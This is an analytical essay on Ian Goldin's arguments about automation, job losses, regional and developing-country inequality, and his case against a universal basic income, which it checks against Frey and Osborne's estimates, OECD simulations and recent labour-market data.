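# Ian Goldin's views on AI, automation, jobs and inequality

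## Which jobs Goldin says machines can take

Ian Goldin is a South African-born economist and Professor of Globalisation and Development at the University of Oxford. He argues that automation could remove a large share of today's jobs, and that the new jobs will mostly go to different people in different places. He worked in development banking before moving to Oxford. Goldin (2021), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists a year at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development in London, then five years running the Development Bank of Southern Africa while advising President Nelson Mandela, then five at the World Bank, where he became a vice president in 2003. In 2006 he became founding director of the Oxford Martin School, a research institute for global problems, and he ran it until 2016. According to his University of Oxford staff profile, *Professor Ian Goldin*, he still leads research groups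 on the future of work, on technological and economic change and on development. He said in January 2021 on *In Conversation With…Ian Goldin*, a podcast by the law firm Lewis Silkin, that he had started the future of work group in 2012.

*Preparing societies for the future of work*, a history the Oxford Martin School published in November 2026, dates the programme to January 2015 and traces it to a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Maike Osborne, a machine learning researcher. Goldin's own date may refer to the work that led up to the study. The study produced the group's best-known figure, that 47% of US jobs are at risk. Goldin speaks of "our calculation" when he gives the figure, but he did not co-write the study, and his account of it differs from Frey and Osborne's in a few important ways.

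### Rules, dexterity and empathy

Goldin bases his argument on tasks. He told Lewis Silkin that machines can increasingly do any rules-based task that requires neither dexterity nor empathy. A rules-based or routine task is one whose steps someone can write down in advance, such as processing a standard form. He used nearly the same test in *Will AI kill developing world growth?*, a BBC article from April 2019. Goldin (2014) had said in *The Future of Machine Intelligence* that machines "can't do wisdom, sensitivity or tenderness".

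The idea is much older than Goldin's use of it. *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018) traces it to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in 1960 that computers have the advantage in routine work because people can specify it in code. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane showed that jobs heavy in routine tasks had been disappearing since 1980, so the criterion already had a good record when Goldin took it up.

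Goldin considers a job vulnerable when machines could do most of the tasks in it. He finds such jobs on production lines, in call centres and in the back offices of law firms, banks, insurers and accountants. He said in 2021 that whether vulnerability leads to displacement, the actual loss of jobs or work to machines, depends on politics and on how readily a society adopts the machines.

Finally, Goldin argued that history offers little reassurance. In a 2018 article for the Financial Times, which The Irish Times also ran as *Five reasons why universal basic income is a bad idea*, he granted that earlier industrial revolutions ended with more and better jobs, but wrote that "This time is different, both in the pace and the reach of change." He said new jobs were growing more slowly than old ones were disappearing, and many were worse, with gig work and short contracts replacing full-time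 careers. He gave no figures for either trend.

Osborne and Frey draw a different lesson from their 47% estimate. Agriculture employed over 40% of the workforce in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. They suggest that someone making the same assessment at the start of the twentieth century would probably have arrived at a similar figure. If that is right, major technologies make roughly half of jobs vulnerable, and the 47% estimate is not evidence that this time is different. Goldin needs evidence about the speed of change, which the estimate does not measure.

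There is also some tension with his other work. In May 2025 he said on the podcast The Web of Us (*How to navigate an entangled future, with Ian Goldin*) that one of his research programmes is about why technology isn't leading to higher growth. If machines were taking over work faster than in any earlier revolution, labour productivity (output per hour worked) should also be rising fast, unless most of the replacement is still to come.

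### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, asked which existing US occupations computers could take over, considering only technical feasibility. They covered 702 occupations, which made up 97% of the US workforce. They took their job descriptions from O\*NET, an American database that draws on surveys of workers and holds some 20,000 separate task descriptions.

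Judging all 702 jobs by hand was impractical, so they had a group of machine learning experts judge 70. The experts read the task descriptions and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the tasks if the relevant data were available. Each of the 70 jobs was then labelled 1 if automatable and 0 if not.

To extend these labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne needed features that every occupation shares. They picked nine O\*NET scores that stand for three "bottlenecks", kinds of work they expected machines to go on finding hard:

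- perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, working in cramped or awkward positions)
- creative intelligence (originality, knowledge of the fine arts)
- social intelligence (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others)

They then trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns a smooth relationship from labelled examples. For each occupation it gives a probability *p* that the label should be 1, and occupations with similar scores get similar probabilities. Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high-risk if *p* was above 0.7, and added up the people working in it:

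share at high risk = (workers in occupations with *p* > 0.7) ÷ (all workers) = 47%

Another 19% of workers were in occupations with a *p* between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% were in occupations below 0.3. The total for occupations above 0.7 is not an expected number of lost jobs, because it counts every worker in an occupation at 0.71 and none in an occupation at 0.69. The value *p* is the model's estimate of the probability that machines could do an occupation as a whole, not the chance that a particular worker will lose a job.

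The experts had labelled waiters as safe from automation, but the model rated them automatable. Osborne and Frey treat the 2016 opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, as proof that the model was right. Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019. Although a machine could do the job, most restaurants went on hiring waiters. The estimate leaves out wages, regulation, customers' tastes and everything else that decides whether an employer buys the machine.

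Goldin calls a job vulnerable when machines could do most of its tasks, whereas the 2013 paper modelled whether they could do the whole occupation. He gives a horizon of about 20 years, while the paper gave an unspecified number of years, possibly a decade or two.

Goldin's most important difference from Frey and Osborne is his use of the term "rules-based". Their premise was that machine learning had begun to reach non-routine work as well, wherever data were plentiful. They count truck and taxi drivers as exposed, although nobody can write down the rules for driving across a city. Their 47% is therefore the share of jobs not protected by their three bottlenecks to automation, rather than the share made up of routine tasks. Goldin keeps two of those bottlenecks, dexterity and empathy, but replaces the third, creativity, with the condition that the work be rules-based.

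His wording of the figure has also changed. In 2014 he said that "47% of future jobs will be taken by machines". This is an unqualified forecast, and it misdescribes the study, which dealt with existing jobs. By 2018 he had softened the claim, saying that up to 47% of US jobs and around 40% of UK and European jobs "could be replaced by machines" over the next 20 years. Frey and Osborne covered only the United States, and for the European figure he cites just "research at the Oxford Martin School". In the 2019 article, almost half of US jobs and about 40% of European ones were "vulnerable" over the coming decades.

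In 2021 he repeated both percentages to Lewis Silkin and said the research did not predict that the losses would happen. Shortly afterwards he added, "But we believe it will happen." The two remarks are compatible, because the percentages measure what is possible and the forecast is Goldin's own. The percentages therefore support his forecast less than they seem to. The Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019) also blurred this distinction, calling the 2013 result "a startling prediction" a year after Frey and Osborne had written that it wasn't one.

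### The lower estimates

In the 2021 interview, Goldin cited much lower estimates from three other organizations. The McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, expected a net loss of less than 10% of jobs. The World Economic Forum expected more new jobs than lost ones. He gave the figure from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as 13%, though the figure in its 2018 study was 14%. He replied that people who lose their jobs will have great difficulty moving into the new ones, which arise in other places and require other skills.

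This is a good reply to a net figure. If 30 people in one region lose their jobs and 28 new jobs appear in another, the net loss is two, but 30 people are out of work. The reply doesn't explain the OECD's 14%, though, because that figure, like the 47%, counts jobs at risk before any new ones appear. Neither calculation includes how easily people can move, and the two figures differ because their methods differ.

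Frey and Osborne gave every truck driver the same score. The OECD researchers, and an earlier University of Mannheim group that arrived at 9%, used a survey that asks individual workers what they do. The researchers say their numbers are smaller mainly because people with the same job title often have different mixes of tasks, and those who spend part of the week negotiating or looking after customers no longer count as high-risk.

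Osborne and Frey reply that the Mannheim model also took in sex, education and income, so a taxi driver with a doctorate counts as safer than one without. They doubt that truck drivers' tasks vary enough to explain such a large gap, and complain that the OECD never published the variation, a complaint Frey repeated to the New Statesman. They also argue that employers can simplify a job until it suits the machine. Farm work in 1900 differed with soil and weather, but nearly all farms in the developed world still ended up with tractors. This seems to me their best point, since it means that today's variety within an occupation is weak protection.

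They add that their model was better than the OECD's at predicting labels it hadn't been shown. This shows that the model can reproduce the experts' opinions, but not that those opinions were right.

Much of the disagreement comes from the cut-off. In the OECD study, 14% of jobs had a risk above 70%, another 32% had a risk between 50% and 70%, and the median job had a risk of 48%. With a cut-off of 50%, the OECD's count would rise to 46%, almost exactly the Oxford figure. Frey and Osborne's own count would change less, because their model put most occupations near the top or bottom of the scale. The headline numbers therefore exaggerate how much the two studies differ on the typical job.

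*Behind the headline number*, a working paper reviewing the Oxford study, makes a more damaging criticism. It argues that the study's main weakness is the subjective decision to label certain occupations fully automatable. It also compared the study's scores with changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018, and found that the scores added nothing to older measures of how routine a job is. This partly supports Goldin, because his simple test of routine work may have forecast job losses just as well as the Oxford figure he attaches to it.

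### Employment in rich countries by 2026

The most direct test is whether people in exposed jobs are losing work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers. Chandar had earlier estimated a 16% decline in the hiring of young people, according to a summary on OxTalks, Oxford's events listing. The two figures don't show a trend, because one measures employment and the other hiring. The 19% is a gap between groups of young workers, which can open without any dismissals if employers hire fewer beginners.

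French data suggest something similar. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

In Canada, however, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests the job market was bad for beginners generally. The American and French comparisons partly account for this by comparing exposed jobs with other jobs, but exposed jobs may differ in other ways, such as how much employers over-hired for them before 2022.

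The Spectator's *The surprising truth about AI and jobs* (2026) cites a European Central Bank study of 5,000 eurozone firms, which found that those adopting AI were 4% more likely to hire. I wouldn't put much weight on this as evidence that AI creates jobs, because the firms buying new technology are probably the ones that were growing anyway.

This evidence can't refute Goldin's claim about vulnerability, and his 20 years, counted from 2018, run to 2038. But steady headcounts are hard to reconcile with his 2018 claim that old jobs were already disappearing faster than new ones arrived. The people who seem to be losing out are graduates and other beginners looking for a first job, whereas his examples were mostly established workers in factories, call centres and back offices.

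### Whether "rules-based" still marks the line

AI capabilities have changed much more than employment has. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. Evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. At the start, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, while its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

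Very little of that work follows rules that anyone could write down beforehand. Gresham College's *The Future of Work* describes machines that now make diagnoses, draft legal arguments, design buildings, write code and even form relationships. Most of these tasks don't follow such rules either.

Under Goldin's test, a machine can take a task that is rules-based and needs neither dexterity nor empathy. As a statement about what machines can do, this has held up well. The test can also be read as a boundary, with all other work safe for people. That reading has failed, at least for creative and professional work done on a screen. His 2021 wording supports only the first reading, but his 2014 remark about wisdom and tenderness fits the second. The Remote Labor Index leaves dexterity and empathy largely untested, because the agents deliver files and do no physical or caring work.

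This changes which jobs are vulnerable as well as how many. Frey and Osborne found that the risk fell steeply as wages and education rose, and they gave application developers a probability of about 4%. According to the Oxford Martin School, White House economists who used the same method found pressure from automation on 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour and on only 4% of those paying over $40. A May 2025 Oxford Martin School talk in Goldin's own field, *AI and the future of work in developing countries*, started from nearly the opposite picture. In it, Pablo Egaña-delSol, a visiting fellow on the future of work programme, describes AI as increasingly affecting highly skilled and educated workers, along with younger adults and women in certain roles. The 47% figure is now probably too low as a count of jobs that machines could technically do, and the list of occupations behind it is out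 of date.

Whether a job is routine still seems to affect how soon machines take it. In an interview, *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem* (Wong, 2026), Johnson said he expected AI by default to replace people doing relatively routine tasks, including white-collar workers early in their careers and staff in information processing and compliance. That would fit the hiring data. Routine work may go first because employers start by handing over the work that is easiest to check.

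In May 2025, Goldin was still saying on the podcast The Web of Us that AI was taking out "repetitive rules-based jobs", and he again made a forecast, that there would be no call centres at all in the future. His website lists two talks on the subject, "AI, Jobs and Inequality" in Oxford in March 2025 and "AI and Jobs" at the Oxford Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium in March 2026. No text or recording of either has been found, so it is unclear whether he still thinks rules-based jobs are the vulnerable ones.

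## Why he expects some places to lose and others to gain

In reply to the lower job-loss estimates, Goldin mainly argues that new jobs will arise in places that the people who lost the old ones cannot easily reach. He expects the losses to fall on old industrial regions within rich countries and, internationally, on poor countries that hoped to grow by exporting cheap goods and services.

### Old industrial regions and thriving cities

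In his 2021 interview with Lewis Silkin, Goldin named the north of England and the American Midwest as places where manufacturing workers would struggle to get to the new jobs. In his Fortune article *The age of the city has not ended*, Goldin (2023) explained why those jobs appear elsewhere. Industry used to settle near waterways, coal mines and farmland, which spread well-paid work around a country. Law firms, banks and consultancies don't need to be near any of these, so they go where skilled workers are, and skilled workers go where they find people like themselves and plenty to do. Goldin therefore calls the world "spiky" rather than flat.

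This would matter less if people could move to where the jobs are. Goldin says high house prices, the time and cost of commuting, and shortages of school and elderly care places keep many working people out of successful cities. He also says people are half as mobile as they were a generation ago, though he gives no source and doesn't say which countries he means.

In *Rebuild for the knowledge economy*, Thrive Global's extract from *Age of the City* (2023), Goldin and his co-author, Tom Lee-Devlin of The Economist, argue that for less skilled workers, the cost of living in a thriving city often more than cancels out the higher wage. A laid-off factory worker who stays put may therefore be making a sensible choice. But when many people stay, too many compete for too few low-skill jobs, and the town gets worse for everyone. Goldin and Lee-Devlin support mobility vouchers, which would help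 displaced workers pay for a move, but they consider the cost of living the bigger problem. That seems right, since a voucher would not help with the higher rent after the move.

A review in The Irish Times (2023) called the book insightful but said it left out deeper causes, including the outsized rewards of finance, the monopoly power of global corporations and the treatment of housing as a commodity. Housing matters to the automation argument because, if London rents keep people from leaving a declining northern town, the harm automation does there depends partly on how many homes London builds.

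Goldin doubted that remote work would rescue places that were falling behind. He told Lewis Silkin that it would help "beautiful places" an hour or two from major cities, because professionals would still go to the office a few times a week. He did not expect it to revive the north of England or the Midwest. By 2023, he reported, office workers in the US, the UK and much of Europe were commuting three days a week on average, which fits his forecast.

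In the same interview, though, he asked why a firm would employ someone in a rich country if someone on the other side of the world could do the job for much less. If work can move from London to Manila, it could presumably also move to Sunderland. Perhaps Sunderland is too far from London for part-time commuters and too expensive to compete for fully remote work, but Goldin doesn't say this explicitly.

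His 2023 article added that generative AI would probably widen the gap between cities and other places, by replacing repetitive work while enriching people at the frontier of technology, law and finance. The early evidence is less clear. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August, describes a study of Chinese online job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. The study found that generative AI had displaced work, disproportionately affecting beginners, highly educated workers and people in well-paid positions, particularly in larger and richer cities. If other countries follow that pattern, AI will cut jobs in the places Goldin expects to gain, which would narrow the gap without helping people in the places that have already lost.

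### The low-wage manufacturing path

Goldin made the international argument in April 2019, in a BBC documentary called *Will AI kill development?* and an accompanying article. Mark Graham, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who took part in the programme, summarises the starting point in a post with the same title (Graham, 2019). Since the Second World War, one country after another has moved workers from farms into factories that make cheap exports, then into more sophisticated products, and finally into services. The first step of this low-wage manufacturing path depends on cheap labour. Goldin cites China, Thailand and Vietnam as countries that took this path, and fears that robots will close it to those that come later.

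An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen without any change in wages. Suppose a garment takes one hour of labour, which costs $2 abroad and $20 at home, and shipping it from abroad costs $3. A machine then cuts the labour to 0.1 hours.

| Labour per garment | Cost if made abroad | Cost if made at home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $2 wages + $3 shipping = $5 | $20 wages |
| 0.1 hours | $0.20 wages + $3 shipping = $3.20 | $2 wages |

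When the labour in each garment falls from an hour to six minutes, the wage saving from producing abroad shrinks from $18 to $1.80, which no longer covers the $3 shipping. Production moves home once a garment takes less than ten minutes of labour. Foreign workers can't win the order back by accepting lower wages, because even if they worked for free, shipping would still cost $3. The rich country gains only six minutes of work for every hour the poor country loses. Goldin made the same point in 2019 when he wrote that robotic processes were coming home rather than jobs.

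He also expected 3D printing and protectionism to speed this up. 3D printing would let people in rich countries make customised clothes and shoes close to home, with little or no shipping. In the example, a $3 tariff has the same effect as doubling the shipping cost, so production comes home once the labour needed falls below 20 minutes instead of ten.

But the table leaves out the price of the machine. If the machine adds more than $3 to the cost of each garment, the old factory abroad is still the cheapest option, at $5.

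### Has production come home?

Reshoring is the return of production from a low-wage country to the rich country where the goods are sold. One prominent attempt failed within months of the documentary. According to Brookings' *Have robots grounded the flying geese?*, Adidas announced in late 2019 that it would close its "Speedfactories" in Germany and the United States. The factories made sports shoes with computerised knitting, robotic cutting and 3D printing, and commentators had cited them as proof that robots would bring manufacturing back.

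Broader studies have found a slower change than the mass return Goldin warned of. *Industrial robotics and the global organisation of production*, an OECD working paper, found that robots in developed economies seemed to be slowing the movement of production abroad but had not yet led firms to bring jobs back. *Robots, shoring patterns and employment*, from SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, likewise concludes that robots reinforce existing sourcing patterns and don't "bring back" jobs.

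Faber, Kilic and colleagues (2025) found in *Global Value Chains in a World of Uncertainty and Automation* that when uncertainty rises in developing countries, firms move production back to rich ones, but only where industrial robots have made this affordable. They found no strong evidence that firms moved to nearby countries instead or spread their orders among more suppliers. In the garment example, the risk of disruption works like an extra shipping charge, which outweighs the wage saving only once robots have made that saving small. This supports Goldin's mechanism, but it also suggests that robots alone are often not enough to bring production back.

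Exporting countries can be hurt even if no factory moves. According to a review on the World Bank's development blog, automation reduced demand for some countries' exports and reduced their workers' employment and earnings, especially in highly automated sectors and areas that relied on exports. Slower offshoring may be even worse for countries just starting to industrialize. When a company decides not to build its first factory in such a country, nobody there loses a job, so the damage doesn't appear in any count of displaced workers.

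### Services, skilled workers and tax

Goldin argued in 2019 that, because of AI, countries that can't industrialise were also losing the option of exporting services instead. Banks, insurers and health companies had moved back-office work to India, Vietnam, South Africa and Morocco. He said that AI was already causing significant job losses in such roles, and that automated call centres were getting better customer ratings than people.

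His other three channels concern who receives the gains. A few firms, mostly in the US and China, dominate AI, and even European and Japanese companies struggle to compete. Skilled workers tend to move to safe, developed cities with the best careers, which leaves poorer countries short of the people they need to use the technology, though he allows for exceptions such as Bangalore. Digital business also reduces tax revenue because it crosses borders and is hard to measure, so governments have less to spend on infrastructure, health and education. These channels reinforce one another, since a country with worse schools and hospitals finds it harder to keep its engineers.

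The World Bank report gives some support to the claim about concentration. The United States still attracts the most top AI talent. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries work on advancing the technology itself, and most adapt existing AI for other businesses.

Goldin did not foresee how much hardware AI would need, though. Low- and middle-income countries supply about a third of the world's exports of goods that go into AI, such as semiconductors and electronics. The largest exporters among them in 2025 were China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. He cited three of these as successes of the low-wage manufacturing path. They can profit from AI because they built their factories earlier, an advantage that countries yet to start building them don't have.

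### Ageing countries, M-Pesa and the optimists

Goldin told Lewis Silkin that automation could relieve labour shortages in Japan, China, much of East Asia and parts of Europe, where the workforce is shrinking fast. He thinks it poses the greatest problem in Africa and Latin America, where large numbers of young people are looking for work.

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, estimates that 1.2 billion people in developing countries will reach working age over the next decade, and that only about 420 million of them can expect to find a job. It stresses that this gap of roughly 800 million predates AI. But this shortage, which worries Goldin, makes any further loss of jobs more serious. Automation in ageing countries may even worsen the shortage elsewhere. As Chinese labour becomes scarce, some factories would normally move to countries with younger populations, but they have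 less reason to move if robots can replace the missing workers.

Goldin also thought digital services might make up for missing infrastructure. His main example was M-Pesa, which more than 60% of Kenyans used in 2019 to send money by mobile phone. It let people make payments without a bank branch nearby. M-Tiba, which used similar technology for health services, had reached more than four million people.

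Benno Ndulu, academic co-director of the Pathways for Prosperity Commission, put the optimists' case in the documentary. The Commission studied how developing countries could benefit from new technology. According to its summary of his argument, *Upcoming: Pathways on the BBC*, Ndulu holds that frontier technologies give these countries a great opportunity to make their economies digital, connected and inclusive, and that they should act at once. Goldin said the Commission and the World Bank had argued that AI and the digital economy could bring education, jobs and incomes even to isolated rural areas. Goldin replied that it was too early to tell whether Kenya's experience could be repeated elsewhere, or whether the benefits would outweigh the lost jobs and taxes.

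M-Pesa was a weak example of AI in 2019, because transferring money by phone doesn't require AI, but it has since become a better one. The World Bank reports that Safaricom, the company behind it, has used AI to judge creditworthiness from people's mobile payments and airtime purchases, with the aim of reaching 18 million people who had no bank account. This helps make up for a shortage of financial records, but access to credit doesn't replace a factory wage, so Goldin's doubt about whether the gains will offset the losses still stands.

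### Whether poor countries have more jobs at risk

In the 2019 article, Goldin gave figures for jobs vulnerable to AI in Europe and the US and added that "an even greater share" was vulnerable in developing countries. He credited research at Oxford but gave no figure for those countries. By 2021 he was saying only that other countries had "a different share".

World Bank research on generative AI suggests the opposite. *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) reports that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, against 14.2% in high-income countries. The shares of jobs it could make more productive are much closer, at 16.2% and 18.7%. An earlier analysis of 25 countries with 3.5 billion people, described in the World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, also found the lowest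 exposure in the poorest countries.

Much of the contradiction comes from what each measure includes. The Oxford method behind the 47% figure covered robots as well as software. To measure exposure to generative AI, researchers ask experts or a language model how far AI could perform or assist with each task in an occupation. A payroll clerk scores high on this measure and a roofer scores low. A sewing machine operator could be vulnerable by the first measure and barely exposed by the second. Poor countries have many farmers, builders and factory workers, so their jobs look at risk when the measure includes robots and fairly safe when it covers only generative AI.

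The World Bank's figures therefore contradict Goldin's sentence as he wrote it, but they don't refute his fears about robots. He said "vulnerable to AI", and for the kind of AI that has spread fastest since 2022, the ranking is reversed. Low wages also protect workers in a way that neither measure captures, because an employer saves ten times as much by replacing a $20 worker as by replacing a $2 one.

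This protection might not last. In one World Bank scenario, AI spreads to routine manual work in factories and on farms, and more than half of employment in low- and middle-income countries becomes exposed by 2035. With moderate progress in AI, the share would be 25%.

Even so, the World Bank sees a high probability that AI will increase inequality between countries, which is also Goldin's conclusion, but its reasoning is different. In April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income ones. That is about a 36-fold gap, while the gap in exposure is only threefold. Poor countries may lose fewer jobs to AI than rich ones and still fall further behind, because their firms use it so little. Goldin's 2019 article focused on the jobs AI would take and gave much less attention to the possibility that AI would barely reach poor countries.

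Workers in poor countries could also experience losses before gains. Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides* describes a study of 135 countries, according to which disruption may come faster than higher productivity where digital infrastructure is weak. Office jobs are few in these countries but unusually valuable. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided only 2% of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but contributed 19% of growth, according to the World Bank.

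### Call centres

Call centres are the best test of Goldin's argument about services because his forecast for them is so definite. In 2025 he predicted that they would disappear altogether. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) put worldwide employment 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Employment had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after more than a decade without a year-on-year fall, and the latest drop was the steepest.

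The timing alone wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, but Revelio, a workforce data firm, also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two had grown together until ChatGPT appeared. Call centres then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing, which a general slump in hiring can't easily explain.

The Philippines, one of the countries Goldin named as vulnerable, has so far gained outsourcing jobs. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan reports industry figures showing that contact centres and business process firms added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. He points out that these totals can't isolate the effect of AI, since firms may cut some jobs while adding others, and might have hired more people without AI. The wider outsourcing industry has also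 lowered its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks this is partly a correction of ambitious expectations, and says it doesn't by itself establish that AI is cutting jobs.

Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippine category is broader than call centres, and the country can win a larger share of a shrinking world market. Revelio found that the decline began in high-income countries, which makes sense if companies first use AI to replace their most expensive staff. AI may also make offshore workers easier to hire. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that removing language barriers makes it easier to trade labour between countries. Earlier research found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%.

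However, cheap labour protects jobs less as AI gets cheaper, and there are signs of this in South Asia. The World Bank reports that generative AI cut monthly job listings there by about 20% in the white-collar occupations it could most easily replace. Hiring slowed more at firms with international connections than at local ones. A 5.3% fall is still far from the disappearance of call centres, but after eight quarters of decline, Goldin's forecast looks more accurate about the direction of the change than about its size.

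Revelio Labs' findings on people who leave call centres only partly fit his argument. In the middle-income countries it studied, better-paid office jobs are growing, but only 10.8% of the workers who move to other jobs reach technical support, customer success, or software and data roles, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. The new jobs are going to different people, as Goldin said they would, but in this case they are in the same countries as the old ones, so skills may be a bigger obstacle than distance.

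## His case against a universal basic income and what he proposes instead

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, whatever their income and whether or not they work. Its supporters often have people like these former call-centre workers in mind. Goldin shares their worry about automation but opposes a UBI. In the Financial Times article of 12 February 2018 that The Irish Times reprinted, he objected that it would cost too much, take money from those who need it most, weaken social ties, discourage people from taking part in society, and let leaders put off a harder discussion about the future of jobs.

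### Cost

The objection about cost and the objection about targeting mostly apply to different versions of the policy. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 adults and spends €9,000 a month on a targeted transfer (a benefit paid only to people in a defined situation, such as unemployment or disability), which gives 10 of them €900 each. If the government shares the same €9,000 among everyone, each adult gets €90, and the 10 original recipients lose €810 each. If it pays everyone €900 instead, those 10 lose nothing, but the total cost rises to €90,000.

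Goldin's objection about cost applies to the €900 UBI. He wrote that a UBI high enough for "a modest but decent standard of living" would be unaffordable even in the richest societies, and that to fund it governments would have to raise taxes steeply or take money from health and education.

But €90,000 is the gross cost, and taxes can recover much of it from people who don't need the payment. Suppose 60 of the 100 adults are well off and 30 are in the middle. The government already has the €9,000 it used to spend on targeted transfers, so it raises the other €81,000 by taxing each of the 60 well-off adults an extra €1,350. They also receive €900, so each ends up €450 worse off. Overall, €27,000 moves from the well-off to the middle group, which is a third of the new tax. BIEN (2017), a network for people interested in basic income, reported that its vice-chair, Karl Widerquist, had accused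 the OECD of confusing gross with net cost.

Widerquist's distinction matters, but it doesn't make the taxes harmless. In the example, someone whose earnings rise enough to move them from the middle group to the well-off one goes from gaining €900 to losing €450, so they lose €1,350 of their extra earnings.

The sums are also large in practice. Philippe Van Parijs and Yannick Vanderborght, two prominent advocates, propose paying everyone a quarter of GDP per person, starting with a smaller payment and letting it grow. Kenworthy (2024), in *Universal basic income*, points out that the full payment would take 25% of GDP, about what many rich democracies spend on their whole welfare state.

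Goldin's objection about cost mostly doesn't apply to a small UBI. Kurowski (2018), who replied to Goldin in a letter, wanted a payment that helps people get out of bed but is too low to let them stay there. In Britain, the Common Sense Policy Group says its starter scheme would reduce poverty dramatically with only modest tax changes and no extra borrowing. But a laid-off worker couldn't live on a small payment, so the government would have to keep most existing benefits.

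The economist Daron Acemoglu also objected to the cost of UBI in *Why Universal Basic Income Is a Bad Idea* (Project Syndicate, 2019). He argued that the taxes needed for a truly universal payment would badly distort the economy, and that scrapping existing programmes to fund it would be worse. Robeyns (2019), in *How to debate universal basic income*, replied that his claim was just as unproven as advocates' claim that the money can be found. She asked both sides to state the size of the payment, who would receive it, how governments would fund it and which programmes they would cut. Goldin gave neither an amount nor a tax rate, so his claim that UBI is "unaffordable" is hard to check.

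### Targeting and the OECD simulation

Goldin's second objection, to the €90 version, is that UBI would increase both inequality and poverty because a general payment leaves less for "the most deserving" while "Billionaires get a little more". He cited the OECD, which had simulated such a reform in a policy brief the previous May (OECD, 2017).

Browne and Immervoll (2018) describe the full method in *Mechanics of replacing benefit systems with a basic income*. They used a computer model that applies each country's tax and benefit rules to a representative sample of households. The simulated reform replaced most working-age benefits, including unemployment benefits, social assistance, family benefits and early retirement pensions, with a flat payment to everyone below retirement age. They first set the payment at the minimum income each country guaranteed to people with no other support. They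 then made it taxable, abolished tax-free allowances, and adjusted the amount until the reform cost the government nothing extra.

| Country | Monthly payment per adult | Poverty line, single person | In poverty, before and after | Gini, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | €527 | €1,074 | 7% → 8% | 24.1 → 24.3 |
| France | €456 | €909 | 6% → 9% | 28.3 → 27.8 |
| Italy | €158 | €737 | 13% → 13% | 32.5 → 32.2 |
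| United Kingdom | £230 | £702 | 10% → 15% | 32.0 → 31.8 |

The poverty line is half the median income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has all the income.

Goldin was right about poverty in three of the four countries but wrong about inequality everywhere except Finland, since it fell slightly in the other three. The gains went mostly to middle-income households, which don't qualify for means-tested benefits. His line about billionaires doesn't fit this simulation either, because the rich would pay tax on the payment and lose their tax-free allowance. A well-paid single person would roughly break even in Finland and the UK, and would often lose money in France.

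He also listed disability and housing benefits among those a UBI would replace. Browne and Immervoll kept housing benefits for tenants and let disabled people keep any higher amount they already received. This strengthens his point about poverty, which rose even with those protections.

In the simulation, new tax revenue covered 60% of the gross cost in Finland and 68% in the UK, so Widerquist is right that much of the money comes back. But the extra tax came to 10.2% of GDP in Finland and 6.1% in the UK, for a payment of half the poverty line or less.

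Losses were especially common among people aged 55 to 64, many of whom receive early retirement pensions or unemployment insurance. This is probably the best argument for Goldin's position, because older workers who lose factory jobs are among the people he worries about most. Kenworthy describes a single person who loses a $50,000 job. Unemployment insurance at 80% of salary would pay them $40,000 a year, while a basic income would pay $10,000 or $20,000.

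That comparison holds only if the person gets the insurance. In about half of OECD countries, fewer than half of active jobseekers receive unemployment support, and stigma stops some poor people from claiming what they are due. In the invented example, an eleventh adult who qualifies but never claims gets nothing from the targeted system and €90 from the universal one. Browne and Immervoll add that targeting gets harder as the line between employment and other kinds of work blurs. If gig work is replacing full-time careers, as Goldin says, more people will go without the benefits he prefers unless governments redesign them.

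### Social ties and the will to work

Goldin's third objection is that work gives people meaning, status, skills and friendships as well as money. He blamed "delinking income and work" for social decay, and pointed to crime, drugs and broken families in places with high unemployment. But people in those places lost their wages along with their jobs, so their troubles don't show what happens when people lose their jobs but still have an income. And a UBI, unlike most unemployment benefits, doesn't stop when the recipient finds a job.

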